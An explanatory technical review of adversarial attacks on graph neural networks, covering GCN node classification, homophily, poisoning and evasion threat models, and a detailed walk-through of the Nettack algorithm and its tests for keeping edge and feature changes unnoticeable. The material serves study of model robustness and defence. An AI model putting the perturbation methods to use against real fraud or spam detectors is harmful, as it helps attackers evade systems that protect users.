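# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: poisoned edges, injected nodes and the reliance on homophily

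## Node classification with graph neural networks, and what an attacker can change

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In a social network, for example, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. Payment records, web pages and the scientific literature can also be represented as graphs. In node classification, the classes of a few nodes are known and a model predicts the classes of the rest, such as the topic of a paper or whether an account is fraudulent. Graph neural networks (GNNs) are now the usual models for this task. A GNN computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, then uses that representation to predict the node's class.

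An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that produces a wrong prediction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. It was not obvious beforehand how well the attacks would work, because a prediction that draws on many nodes might be harder to upset than one that draws on a single node, but a change to one node can also affect others. In the paper's experiments, a few changes cut accuracy sharply, and many papers on attacks and defences followed.

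### The graph convolutional network

Cora, a citation network, will serve as the running example. Its nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, its classes are seven topics (neural networks and theory are two of them), and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper also has a feature vector with 1,433 entries, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most attack papers still take as their first victim, the graph convolutional network (GCN). With two layers it computes

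Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽¹⁾ ) · W⁽²⁾ )

X is the feature matrix, with one row per paper and one column per word. Â comes from the adjacency matrix A, which holds a 1 wherever two papers share a citation link and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links every paper to itself, so that its own words count too, and gives Ã = A + I. Each entry is then scaled by the degrees of the two papers, Âᵤᵥ = Ãᵤᵥ / √(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ), where d̃ᵤ is the number of links paper u has, including the one to itself. W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ are weight matrices. On Cora, W⁽¹⁾ turns 1,433 word entries into 16 numbers, and W⁽²⁾ turns those into seven scores, one per topic. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax converts the seven scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct topic a high probability on the labelled papers.

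Suppose paper P has two links, one to Q, which has no other links, and one to R, which has seven links in all. Counting self-links, the degrees of P, Q and R are 3, 2 and 8. Multiplying by Â in one layer makes P's new representation 0.33 times its own vector, plus 0.41 times Q's, plus 0.20 times R's. This is only loosely a weighted average, because the weights need not add up to one. A neighbour with few links counts for more than one with many.

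The second layer repeats the operation on the first layer's output. By then R's representation includes information from each of R's other neighbours, so those papers also affect P's representation, even though P has no link to them. A GCN with k layers draws only on nodes up to k steps away, so a two-layer GCN uses the two-hop neighbourhood, and papers three steps from P contribute nothing. An attacker can therefore alter the prediction for P without changing P's own features or links.

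The links improve the model's accuracy considerably. In Kipf and Welling's experiments, the GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly, while a similar network that used only the papers' words reached 55.1%. On Citeseer, another citation network, the GCN reached 70.3% and the words-only network 46.5%. The gap was narrower on PubMed, a larger citation network of medical papers, at 79.0% against 71.4%. These results are old and used only 20 labeled papers per topic, but they show how much the predictions depend on edges, which a structure attack corrupts.

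### The linear surrogate and the classification margin

Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, and an attacker could add or remove an edge at any of them. To find the most damaging pair, the attacker needs a quick way to predict the effect of each change, usually without access to the victim's weights. Zügner and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim, and made it as simple as they could. They dropped the ReLU, the only nonlinear step between the two layers. The formula then collapses:

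softmax( Â · (Â X W⁽¹⁾) · W⁽²⁾ ) = softmax( Â² X W ), with W = W⁽¹⁾W⁽²⁾

Since training has to learn both weight matrices anyway, a single matrix W can replace their product. The softmax matters little here too, because the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their raw scores. The score of paper v for topic c is then a plain sum over papers u:

score(v, c) = Σᵤ [Â²]ᵥᵤ · [XW]ᵤ꜀

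The second factor is the score that paper u would get for the topic from its words alone. The first is the weight of u in v's score, which depends only on the links. For P in the small case above, Q has weight 0.34, P itself 0.32 and R 0.09, while a paper whose only link goes to R has weight 0.05. With W fixed, adding an edge changes these weights but not the word scores, so the attacker can calculate its effect without retraining.

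In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed the same kind of linear model for a different reason, to cut needless computation, and found that it did not reduce accuracy in many applications. That makes the surrogate plausible but does not establish that the same edge changes mislead both the linear model and the full GCN, which is why Zügner and colleagues trained a full model on the altered graph and measured the damage there.

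The classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, is the usual measure of how close a prediction is to failing. If the model gives P a probability of 0.6 for neural networks, its true topic, and 0.3 for theory, the next most likely topic, the margin is 0.3. If an attack changes these probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the margin becomes −0.1 and the model misclassifies P. Some papers compute the margin from log-probabilities instead, which changes its size but not its sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the victim's margin as low as possible.

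### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps on Cora because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency of connected nodes to share a class or have similar features is called homophily. The opposite, heterophily, is when connected nodes mostly differ. The homophily ratio h is the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class.

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports h for five graphs used to test attacks. The last column of the table adds the value expected if edges were independent of class. When the classes are equally large, this value is one divided by the number of classes.

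| Graph | Nodes | Classes | h | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 2,485 | 7 | 0.804 | 0.14 |
| PubMed (papers) | 19,717 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.33 |
| Citeseer (papers) | 2,110 | 6 | 0.736 | 0.17 |
| FB100 (Facebook users) | 2,032 | 2 | 0.531 | 0.50 |
| Snap Patents (patents) | 4,562 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.20 |

FB100's homophily ratio of 0.53 is only slightly above the 0.50 expected by chance. In Snap Patents, the task is to predict when a patent was granted, and many links connect patents from different periods because patents cite older ones.

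The ratio h can be high simply because one class is much larger than the others. *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Lim, Hohne and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a graph in which 99% of nodes belong to one class, so almost every edge would join two nodes of that class even if the edges were random. The paper proposes a corrected measure that counts only the homophily beyond what class sizes explain. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) applies a similar correction and finds that most of the two-class datasets it examines are heterophilous, although all of them look homophilous by the plain ratio.

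Published homophily values also vary with the version of the graph. For the full Snap Patents graph of 2.9 million patents, Lim and colleagues give 0.073 and *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* gives 0.22; the 0.134 in the table is for a small sample. All three values suggest a graph without homophily, so the exact figure matters little. Graphs with the same or similar names can also differ. Cora-ML, which Zügner and colleagues attacked, has 2,810 papers and is a different graph from Cora. Their Citeseer is smaller than the original, which has 3,327 papers, because they kept only the largest connected component.

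Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, still tested attacks on the old citation networks Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, along with one large graph and two heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) gives h as 0.23 for Chameleon and 0.22 for Squirrel. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, notes that researchers now consider the small citation networks too small to tell good models apart. Larger tests often use ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,343 papers and 40 classes. *Key Principles* gives its h as 0.65, while *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) gives 0.70.

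### Who attacks, and with what means

Citation networks such as Cora, where nobody gains much from a misclassified paper, stand in for systems that have real adversaries. Zügner and colleagues had in mind spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews. They described a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and edits them so that the model misclassifies another account. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds fraudsters who fake connections to customers with high credit scores, and spammers who create fake followers to spread false news further. A seller of fake reviews can easily open new accounts and control them, but cannot delete a stranger's purchases. Citation networks are an imperfect stand-in for fraud graphs because, according to Bahi, fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover, so a fraud graph often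 lacks the homophily that makes Cora easy for a GCN.

Attacks differ in what they change. A feature attack alters the entries of X. A structure attack adds or deletes edges between existing nodes. A node injection attack adds new nodes, with features and edges chosen by the attacker, and leaves the existing nodes and edges unchanged. Early work concentrated on altering existing edges and features. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that this requires permission to modify parts of the graph the attacker may not own, and that such edits can easily trigger alarms. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also says that changing existing edges is often impractical, and reports a shift towards injection.

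An attacker may try to change the prediction for one chosen node (a targeted attack) or to lower accuracy over all test nodes (a global attack, which many papers call untargeted). In targeted attacks, Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the nodes the attacker controls. A direct attack edits the target's own edges or features, while an influencer attack edits only other nodes and relies on the two-hop dependence described above.

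Poisoning and evasion attacks differ in when the attacker changes the graph. A poisoning attacker changes it before the owner trains the model, so the changes affect the learned weights as well as the input. An evasion attacker changes it after training, which leaves the weights as they are. Nettack, which aims to change the prediction for one chosen node, can be used for either type of attack, whereas Metattack is a poisoning attack.

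Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights. Ngo and colleagues consider this assumption often unrealistic, though it shows the worst case. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the weights, and can train a surrogate model. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels, but in the version Jin and colleagues describe, the attacker can still see the graph and its features and query the model for its output. A result in one setting is little evidence about another, so a comparison of attacks has to use the same setting for all of them.

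Finally there is the budget Δ, the largest number of changes the attacker may make. If A′ and X′ are the altered matrices, the constraint in its common form is

Σᵤ<ᵥ |Aᵤᵥ − A′ᵤᵥ| + Σᵤ Σᵢ |Xᵤᵢ − X′ᵤᵢ| ≤ Δ

so that each added or deleted edge, and each changed feature entry, costs one unit. Targeted attacks typically get a handful of changes; Zhu and colleagues, for example, allowed as many as the target has neighbours. Global attacks usually get a percentage of all edges, and such percentages can look smaller than they are. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML means 798 changes, while the average paper there has 5.68 links. An attacker who concentrates those changes can rewrite many neighbourhoods completely. For that reason they argue for a second, local limit on the changes at each node.

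### Why poisoning suits the usual test

Kipf and Welling trained their model on Cora with only 140 labels, but with the words and links of all 2,708 papers, including those whose topics it had to predict. This is called transductive learning, because the test nodes are already in the graph during training. In inductive learning, the model has to classify nodes that arrive later. Most attack studies are also transductive, commonly with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, as in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues.

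Zügner and colleagues pointed out that if the owner trains on the same graph that contains the test nodes, a false edge at a test node is already present during training, and the model learns from it. The attacker then faces a two-level problem of choosing the altered graph that does the most harm after the owner fits new weights to it. This is harder to compute than evasion, where the weights stay fixed, because in principle every candidate change requires a new training run. The linear surrogate is one way to avoid this repeated training.

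Evasion, by contrast, fits the transductive setting badly. Gosch and colleagues proved this with a trivial defence. The defender keeps a copy of the clean training graph and uses it for every prediction, ignoring whatever graph comes in. Accuracy stays the same, and no evasion attack has any effect. The defence is impractical because it also ignores legitimate changes, but it would score perfectly on a transductive evasion test. They found a similar problem when they trained a flexible GNN against attacks on Cora, using labels guessed from the clean graph for the unlabelled papers. Its accuracy hardly changed under severe perturbation because the network had memorised which features went with which guessed label. *EvA* (2025), a newer attack paper, also warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness.

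On Cora and similar datasets, poisoning results are a safer guide than evasion results to how well a defence works, because a defender given a poisoned graph has no clean copy to memorise. Evasion results on these graphs still show how an ordinary GCN reacts, since it does not store its training graph. Evasion becomes a realistic threat when a system, such as a shop or social network, must constantly accept new nodes and edges, because malicious changes can arrive among the legitimate ones.

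## Why averaging over neighbours lets a few edges change a prediction

### A worked example

In a simple example, a graph has two classes, and each node has one number as its feature, +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The model takes the unweighted average of the features of a node and its neighbours, and predicts the first class if the result is positive. This amounts to one layer of a GCN without the weight matrix or the scaling by degree.

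Node v is in the first class. It has three neighbours, two like itself and one unlike, so its average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the model classifies it correctly. Now an attacker links v to k further nodes of the second class. Each new edge takes one off the sum and adds one to the number of terms, which gives

(2 − k)/(4 + k)

The average is 0.2 with one false edge, 0 with two, and −0.14 with three, at which point the model puts v in the wrong class. The attacker did not have to change v's feature or any of its real edges.

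Deleting edges has less effect here. If the attacker deletes the edge to one of v's like neighbours, v's average falls to (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Deleting the edges to both leaves only v's own +1 and the unlike neighbour's −1, which average to 0. No like neighbours then remain, so deletion alone can never make v's average negative.

A second node, w, has ten times as many neighbours in the same proportion, 20 like and 10 unlike. Its average starts at 11/31, or 0.35. With k false edges it becomes (11 − k)/(31 + k), which does not turn negative until k = 12.

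| False edges k | Average of v (3 neighbours) | Average of w (30 neighbours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.24 |
| 11 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.63 | −0.02 |

In general, a node with *a* like neighbours and *b* unlike ones is misclassified once the number of false edges, *k*, exceeds 1 + *a* − *b*. A high degree therefore protects a node only if most of its neighbours are in the same class. A node with 15 like and 15 unlike neighbours has the same degree as *w*, but two false edges are enough to change its predicted class.

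Changing w's prediction takes more false edges than changing v's, but fewer in proportion to its degree. Twelve edges are 40% of w's existing links, while three are 100% of v's. This affects how to interpret experiments, because many let the budget grow with the target's degree. Zügner and colleagues allowed the degree plus two, which would be 5 changes for v and 32 for w, more than enough for both. With such budgets they found high-degree nodes only slightly harder to attack, whereas a fixed budget of five edges would leave w safe.

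The example also shows that removing a like neighbour has the same effect as adding an unlike one. Each lowers the sum by one, so w would also change class if it lost 12 of its 20 like neighbours. But most nodes have few edges to lose. In the version of Cora with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links, the average paper has about four links, so an attacker can choose among roughly four deletions and nearly 2,500 insertions.

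### A theorem for homophilous graphs

Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of the example for a two-layer model with any number of classes, C. Their Theorem 1 concerns a targeted evasion attack under simplified conditions.

- A node's features are a noisy copy of its class. They form a vector with C entries, in which the entry for the node's own class gets an extra weight p and all entries share the remaining 1 − p equally.
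- A share h of each node's neighbours has the node's own class, and the rest fall evenly into the other classes.
- The training set has at least one node from each class, and all nodes close to the training nodes and to the target have the same degree d.
- The model is a linear GNN that takes plain averages, as in the example.
- The attacker makes a single change, which involves the target and one other node that the model classifies correctly. The paper calls this other node the gambit and writes dₐ for its degree.

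The attack loss is the negative of the classification margin, so a higher loss means the prediction is closer to being wrong. The theorem requires the homophily h to be at least 1/C, the level expected by chance with C equally large classes. Cora's homophily is far above this.

Under these conditions, the attack loss rises only if the change reduces homophily. The attacker has to add an edge (or a longer path) between the target and a node of another class, or remove one between the target and a node of its own class. By the same theorem, a direct change to the target's own edges raises the loss more than an indirect change further away.

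The proof begins with the clean graph. After two rounds of averaging, all training nodes of one class have the same vector, with one value in the entry for their own class and another value in all the other entries. One such vector per class makes a C × C matrix. This matrix has an inverse, and if the inverse serves as the weight matrix W, the model gives every training node its correct label with a margin of exactly 1. The proof then changes one edge, keeps W and calculates the new margin. Adding an unlike neighbour lowers the margin by

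(d+1)(C−1) · [ (d+1)dₐ(hC−1) + (d+dₐ+2)(C−1) ] / [ (dₐ+1)² · (d(hC−1) + C−1)² ]

Removing a like neighbour lowers it by the same amount, and adding a like neighbour or removing an unlike one raises it by that amount. If h ≥ 1/C, then hC − 1 is zero or positive, so the expression is positive and the direction of the effect cannot reverse. If h < 1/C, the term in square brackets can be negative when both nodes have many neighbours. The paper's second theorem covers this case.

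The formula for an indirect change is the same except that (d+1)(C−1) replaces (d+dₐ+2)(C−1). The replacement is always smaller, which proves the second statement. With values close to Cora's (seven classes, h = 0.8, and four neighbours each for the target and the gambit), one direct change lowers the margin from 1 to 0.69, and one indirect change lowers it to 0.75. Neither is enough to flip the prediction. The theorem only shows which changes push it in the harmful direction.

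The added neighbour's degree makes a large difference in this formula. With the other values unchanged, a neighbour with a single link lowers the margin by 0.82, while one with 20 links lowers it by 0.07. Consistent with this, *DeepInsight* (2021) reports that Nettack tends to link its target to nodes of low degree, especially in sparse graphs such as Citeseer, Cora and PubMed.

### The test with one edge per target

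Real graphs break most of these assumptions, since degrees vary widely and citations are not spread evenly across the other topics. Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the theorem using Nettack, limited to one edge change per target. They drew three sets of 60 random targets from each graph and examined the changes that were effective against nodes the surrogate GCN had classified correctly.

| Graph | Effective changes | Additions | Changes that reduced homophily |
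|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.33% | 100% |
| PubMed | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% |

Only one of the 424 changes was a deletion, and it removed an edge between two papers on the same topic. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because about 86% of random new edges join nodes of different classes when there are seven equally large classes. With PubMed's three classes the figure is only 67%, so 153 out of 153 is strong support for the theorem. The result is less surprising, though, because Nettack picks its changes with a linear two-layer surrogate that closely resembles the model in the theorem. The test is therefore a better check of the theorem's assumptions about the graph than of those about the model.

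The theorem does not explain why nearly all the changes were additions, because it treats adding an unlike neighbour and removing a like one as equally damaging. That equality comes partly from a shortcut in the proof, which keeps the divisor of the average fixed when an edge changes. For node v, the shortcut would turn (2 − k)/(4 + k) into (2 − k)/4, and the first deletion would lower the average as much as the first insertion.

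### Insertion, deletion and the breakdown point

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, compared the effects of inserting and deleting a single edge. They trained a two-layer GCN, kept its weights fixed, and tried every possible change of one edge at every node. On Cora, at least one insertion changed the prediction for 79.57% of the nodes, but a deletion could do so for only 14.26%. On Citeseer, the figures were 84.66% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change affected no more nodes than insertion alone, so wherever a deletion worked, some insertion worked too.

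These numbers are a worst case, because the attacker could try each edge on the actual model and keep the best. They also include changed predictions for nodes that the GCN had already misclassified. Even so, they are much higher than the worked example suggests, where v has only three neighbours and still withstands two false edges. One of the Cora nodes that changed class had a degree of 12, and every node in its two-hop neighbourhood shared its class. By the rule from the example, flipping it should have taken more than a dozen false edges.

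The example is too optimistic because all its features have the same size. In a trained GCN, some papers contain words that point to a topic much more strongly than others, and the attacker is free to pick the most extreme paper in the graph. To describe how much harm such an outlier can do, Chen and colleagues borrow the breakdown point from robust statistics. Let N be the set of values that a function combines, here those of a node and its neighbours, and suppose an attacker adds m false values. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction

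m / (|N| + m)

at which the false values can move the result arbitrarily far. For the mean, a single false value is enough. If v gains one neighbour with the value −x, its average becomes (2 − x)/5, which falls without limit as x grows. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of 1/(|N| + 1), or 1/5 for v and 1/32 for w. No function can have a lower one, since m is at least 1. The same holds for the weighted mean in a GCN, because all its weights are positive. The median, by contrast, has a breakdown point of 1/2, the highest possible.

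After an attacker deletes edges, the result is still an average of some of the original values, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them. An inserted edge can bring in a value more extreme than any the node had before, which is the main reason insertion is more powerful than deletion.

The breakdown point is limited as an explanation because no real node has an infinite value. Cora's features are all zeros and ones, and the weights of a trained GCN are finite. The number of edges an attack needs therefore depends on how extreme the available nodes are. In the example, flipping w takes 12 ordinary neighbours, or one with a value below −11. The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently extreme neighbour is available for most nodes in Cora and Citeseer.

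A high breakdown point also does not protect against a larger number of ordinary neighbours. Even if the model in the worked example used the median, v would change class at the third false edge, because four of its seven values would then be −1.

### Attacks that leave the target's own edges alone

In a two-layer GCN, an attacker can also affect v through its neighbours. Suppose v's neighbour u is like v and has three neighbours, all like itself. In the first layer, u's average is 1. A false edge between u and an unlike node lowers it to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. In the second layer, v averages four first-layer results, including its own, so the drop of 0.4 at u lowers v's result by only 0.1. A false edge at v itself would have lowered v's first-layer average by 0.3.

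The gap between direct and indirect attacks is wider in experiments than in the formulas in Theorem 1. Chen and colleagues ran Nettack as an evasion attack on 1,000 targets with budgets of one to five changes. They multiplied the accuracy at each budget by that budget and added up the results, so a model that makes no errors scores 15. On Cora, a GCN that kept its clean accuracy of 86.6% at every budget would score 13.0. Indirect attacks reduced the score to 9.50 and direct attacks to 2.05. On PubMed, the score was 9.12 under indirect attacks and 1.14 under direct attacks.

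Poisoning attacks show a similar pattern. In *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad (2023) found that a direct attack often needed only one or two changes. They allowed up to 50 changes for indirect attacks and 20 for direct ones, but found indirect attacks considerably easier to defend against. An attacker who cannot edit the target's own links is therefore at a disadvantage, but not powerless.

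When Chen and colleagues replaced the GCN's weighted mean with a median and changed nothing else, the same score on Cora under direct attack rose from 2.05 to 4.59. This supports their explanation that averaging is to blame, but 4.59 is still far below 13.0, so the mean can account for only part of the weakness.

### Lower homophily does not always mean lower accuracy

By Theorem 1, an effective attack on a homophilous graph must reduce homophily. Zhu and colleagues point out that the converse is false, since many changes reduce homophily but do little damage. For example, the first 11 false edges added to node w all lower the homophily ratio, but w is still classified correctly.

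Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, studied much larger changes by adding more and more edges between different classes to Cora and measuring a GCN's accuracy on each new graph. In one version the edges followed a fixed pattern, and nodes of one class, for example, received new neighbours equally from two specific other classes. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the new edges came to dominate. When h had dropped from 0.81 to 0.25, the GCN's accuracy was 86%, higher than on the original graph.

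The recovery is possible because a GCN needs nodes of the same class to have similar neighbourhoods, and nodes of different classes to have different ones, but does not need neighbours to be alike. In an extreme case, every +1 node has only −1 neighbours and every −1 node has only +1 neighbours. An average over the neighbours alone then gives −1 for the +1 class and +1 for the −1 class, and a model trained on this graph learns to reverse the signs. Theorem 1 excludes this adjustment because it holds the weights fixed.

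Ma and colleagues worked out the condition for a random graph with two classes, in which two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p and two nodes of different classes with probability q. In their setting, averaging over neighbours makes a node less likely to be misclassified than using its own features if its degree is greater than

(p + q)² / (p − q)²

If edges within a class are nine times as likely as edges between classes, the threshold is about 1.6, so two neighbours are enough. The same is true if edges between classes are nine times as likely as edges within a class. When p is only one and a half times q, a node needs more than 25 neighbours, and when p equals q no number is enough. Averaging therefore fails when neighbourhoods no longer distinguish the classes, and the number of unlike neighbours alone does not determine whether this happens.

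In another version of the experiment, Ma and colleagues added the cross-class edges at random. This left no pattern to learn, and accuracy kept falling as the edges accumulated. A few such edges did little harm, though, because the original edges still dominated. The baseline attack DICE also chooses edges at random, removing them within classes and adding them between classes. To be effective with only a few edges, an attack has to choose both the node and its new neighbour carefully.

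More recent work supports the view that homophily is only part of the explanation. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, also added cross-class edges to Cora and again saw accuracy fall and then recover. On Squirrel, which has little homophily, adding such edges improved the GCN's accuracy. They also built a graph from two separate copies of Cora with identical features and made each copy its own class. Every edge joined nodes of the same class, so h was 1, but the GCN did no better than guessing. Each node had a counterpart in the other class with the same features and the same neighbourhood, so averaging produced the same result for both.

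The homophily ratio of a whole graph is a poor measure of how much damage an attack has done. Adding one unlike edge to Cora lowers the ratio by less than 0.0002, yet for most nodes in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one well-chosen added edge was enough to change that node's prediction. Ma and colleagues added edges following a pattern that lowered the ratio by more than 0.5, and the GCN became more accurate.

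## Nettack: changing the prediction for one chosen node

A targeted attack is mainly a search for the most damaging edge. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches over edges and features together. Later papers still use it as a standard baseline. The original experiments covered undefended models published between 2014 and 2017, so the reported numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

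### Replacing the two-level problem

Call the target v and its original class c₀. The attacker looks for an altered graph, within the budget, that maximises

max over c ≠ c₀ of [ ln Z\*(v, c) − ln Z\*(v, c₀) ]

Z\* is the output of the GCN after the owner has trained it on the altered graph. The expression is the negative of the classification margin, computed from log-probabilities, so a positive value means that the GCN misclassifies v. The problem is hard to solve because each candidate graph would need its own training run. Earlier poisoning attacks on simpler models used gradients for such problems, but a GCN has many weights and the graph's edges are discrete.

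Zügner and colleagues avoid the inner problem altogether. They train the linear surrogate once, on the clean graph, and keep its weight matrix W fixed while they choose the changes. The quantity to maximise becomes the surrogate loss,

Lₛ = max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]ᵥ꜀ − [Â²XW]ᵥ꜀₀

The search thus leaves out the ReLU and the effect of false edges on training, so the real test of the attack is whether it works on a GCN trained afterwards on the altered graph.

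### The greedy search

Even with W fixed, an attacker cannot try every combination of changes. In a graph of 2,810 papers, there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to choose five edge changes at a single target. Nettack instead makes one change at a time:

1. For every permitted edge flip (adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one), compute the surrogate loss that would result.
2. Do the same for every permitted feature flip, which adds a word to a paper or removes one.
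3. Make the single change with the highest loss, then start again from the altered graph until the budget runs out.

This greedy procedure can miss two changes that work well together but poorly alone, but it is fast if scoring each candidate takes little computation.

Feature flips are easy because the loss is linear in X. If c is currently the strongest wrong class, adding word i to paper u changes the gap between c and c₀ by

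[Â²]ᵥᵤ · (Wᵢ꜀ − Wᵢ꜀₀)

The first factor is the weight of paper u in the target's score, and the second is how strongly the word favours the wrong class. Removing the word has the opposite effect.

Edge flips are harder because they alter Â² itself. Recomputing that matrix for thousands of candidates would be far too slow. With self-links included, however, each of its entries has a simple form:

[Â²]ᵥᵤ = (1/√(d̃ᵥ d̃ᵤ)) · Σₖ Ãᵥₖ Ãₖᵤ / d̃ₖ

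The sum runs over all papers k that have a link to both v and u. Flipping the edge between papers m and n can change only the terms for k = m and k = n, and possibly the degrees in front of the sum. The program subtracts the two old terms and adds the two new ones, which takes the same time whatever the size of the graph. It also needs only the target's row of Â², and most entries in that row are zero because a two-layer GCN uses only the two-hop neighbourhood.

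Paper P from the first example has links to Q and R, and Q's weight in P's score is (1/3 + 1/2)/√(3·2) = 0.34. Suppose an attacker links P to S, a theory paper whose only other link is to T, a theory paper with no other links. P's degree rises from 3 to 4, so Q's weight falls to (1/4 + 1/2)/√(4·2) = 0.27. S gets a weight of 0.17 and T gets 0.12. Assume that P's whole original neighbourhood is on neural networks, that R's other neighbours have no further links, and that each paper's words favour its own topic by one point. The surrogate loss then rises from −1.06 to −0.61, which is still too low to change P's prediction. The new edge would change it only if the words of S and T each favoured theory by more than 3.1 points.

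The running time of the whole attack is

O( Δ · |𝒜| · (N·t + D) )

where 𝒜 is the set of nodes the attacker controls, N is the number of nodes, t is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D is the number of features. In each of the Δ rounds, every controlled node has at most N possible edge flips, each of which requires up to t updated weights, and D possible feature flips at constant cost. In a sparse graph t is much smaller than N.

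### Why raw gradients mislead

An attacker can score edges with less computation by treating each entry of A as a continuous number, computing the gradient of the loss for all entries at once, and flipping the entry with the steepest slope in the harmful direction. But the attacker can add only whole edges, and the slope at 0 describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of one.

In the earlier example with features of +1 and −1, node v has an average of 0.5. Adding a false edge of strength t to a node with feature −1 changes this average to (2 − t)/(4 + t). The slope at t = 0 is −0.375, so the gradient estimate for a full edge (t = 1) is 0.125, but the actual average is 0.2.

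With a GCN's degree scaling, even the sign can be wrong. Take a single layer without weights, a paper with the value 1 and no links, and a second paper with the value 1.3 and one link elsewhere. An edge of strength t between them gives the first paper a new value of

1/(1 + t) + 1.3t/√((1 + t)(2 + t))

The slope at t = 0 is −0.08, which suggests that the edge would lower the value, but adding the whole edge raises it from 1 to 1.03. Zügner and colleagues plotted the surrogate loss for several entries of A and found the same kind of reversal in some of them.

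*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) also identifies inaccurate gradients as the main obstacle to using standard gradient attacks on graphs. It instead uses integrated gradients, which add up the slope at many points between no edge and a whole edge. For a single edge, the exact integral equals the true change, which is −0.3 for node v. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) describes another error. When two edges meet at the same node, changing one alters the gradient of the other, so an attacker who flips both based on one gradient misjudges their joint effect. Nettack avoids both problems because it calculates the effect of each whole edge and recalculates after every change. However, its scores are exact only for the surrogate and approximate for the victim.

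### Direct and influencer attacks

The attacker controls a set 𝒜 of nodes. It may change a node's features only if the node is in 𝒜, and may add or remove an edge only if at least one of the edge's ends is in 𝒜. 𝒜 contains only the target in a direct attack and only other nodes in an influencer attack.

Zügner and colleagues' conference slides give everyday examples of direct and influencer attacks. The owner of a website or account can attack directly by editing its content, buying followers or unfollowing untrusted users. An influencer attack might involve hijacking the accounts of the target's friends or building a link farm, a group of pages that exist only to link to others. In the experiments, the influencers were five random neighbours of the target.

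### Two tests for unnoticeable changes

People can judge by eye whether an altered image looks normal, but they cannot do this with a graph of thousands of nodes. Zügner and colleagues therefore added two statistical conditions to the budget, and Nettack discards any change that violates either one.

The first condition concerns degrees. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls off roughly as a power law, d^(−α). The test fits such a curve to the degrees of the original graph, to those of the altered graph, and to both sets pooled together. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of each fit, the test statistic is

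Λ = 2 · [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(pooled) ]

A large Λ means that two separate curves fit much better than a shared one, which suggests that the degree distributions differ. A conventional test at the 5% level would accept any value up to 3.84. Nettack accepts only values below about 0.004, a limit that two independent samples from the same power law would exceed 95% of the time. An attacked graph can still pass because it isn't independent of the original, and nearly all its degrees are unchanged. An edge flip changes only two degrees, so the program can also update Λ in constant time. The formula for ℓ in the 2018 paper had a wrong sign, and the project page at the Technical University of Munich records a correction to the paper and code in December 2021.

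The second condition concerns words. Removing a word is always allowed, but a new word has to fit the words already in the paper. The test uses a second graph, in which the nodes are words and an edge joins two words that occur together in at least one paper. Starting from a random word in the paper, a random walker takes one step. If Sᵤ is the set of words in paper u, and dⱼ is the number of words that occur with word j, the walker reaches word i with probability

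p(i | Sᵤ) = (1/|Sᵤ|) · Σ 1/dⱼ, summed over the words j in Sᵤ that occur with i

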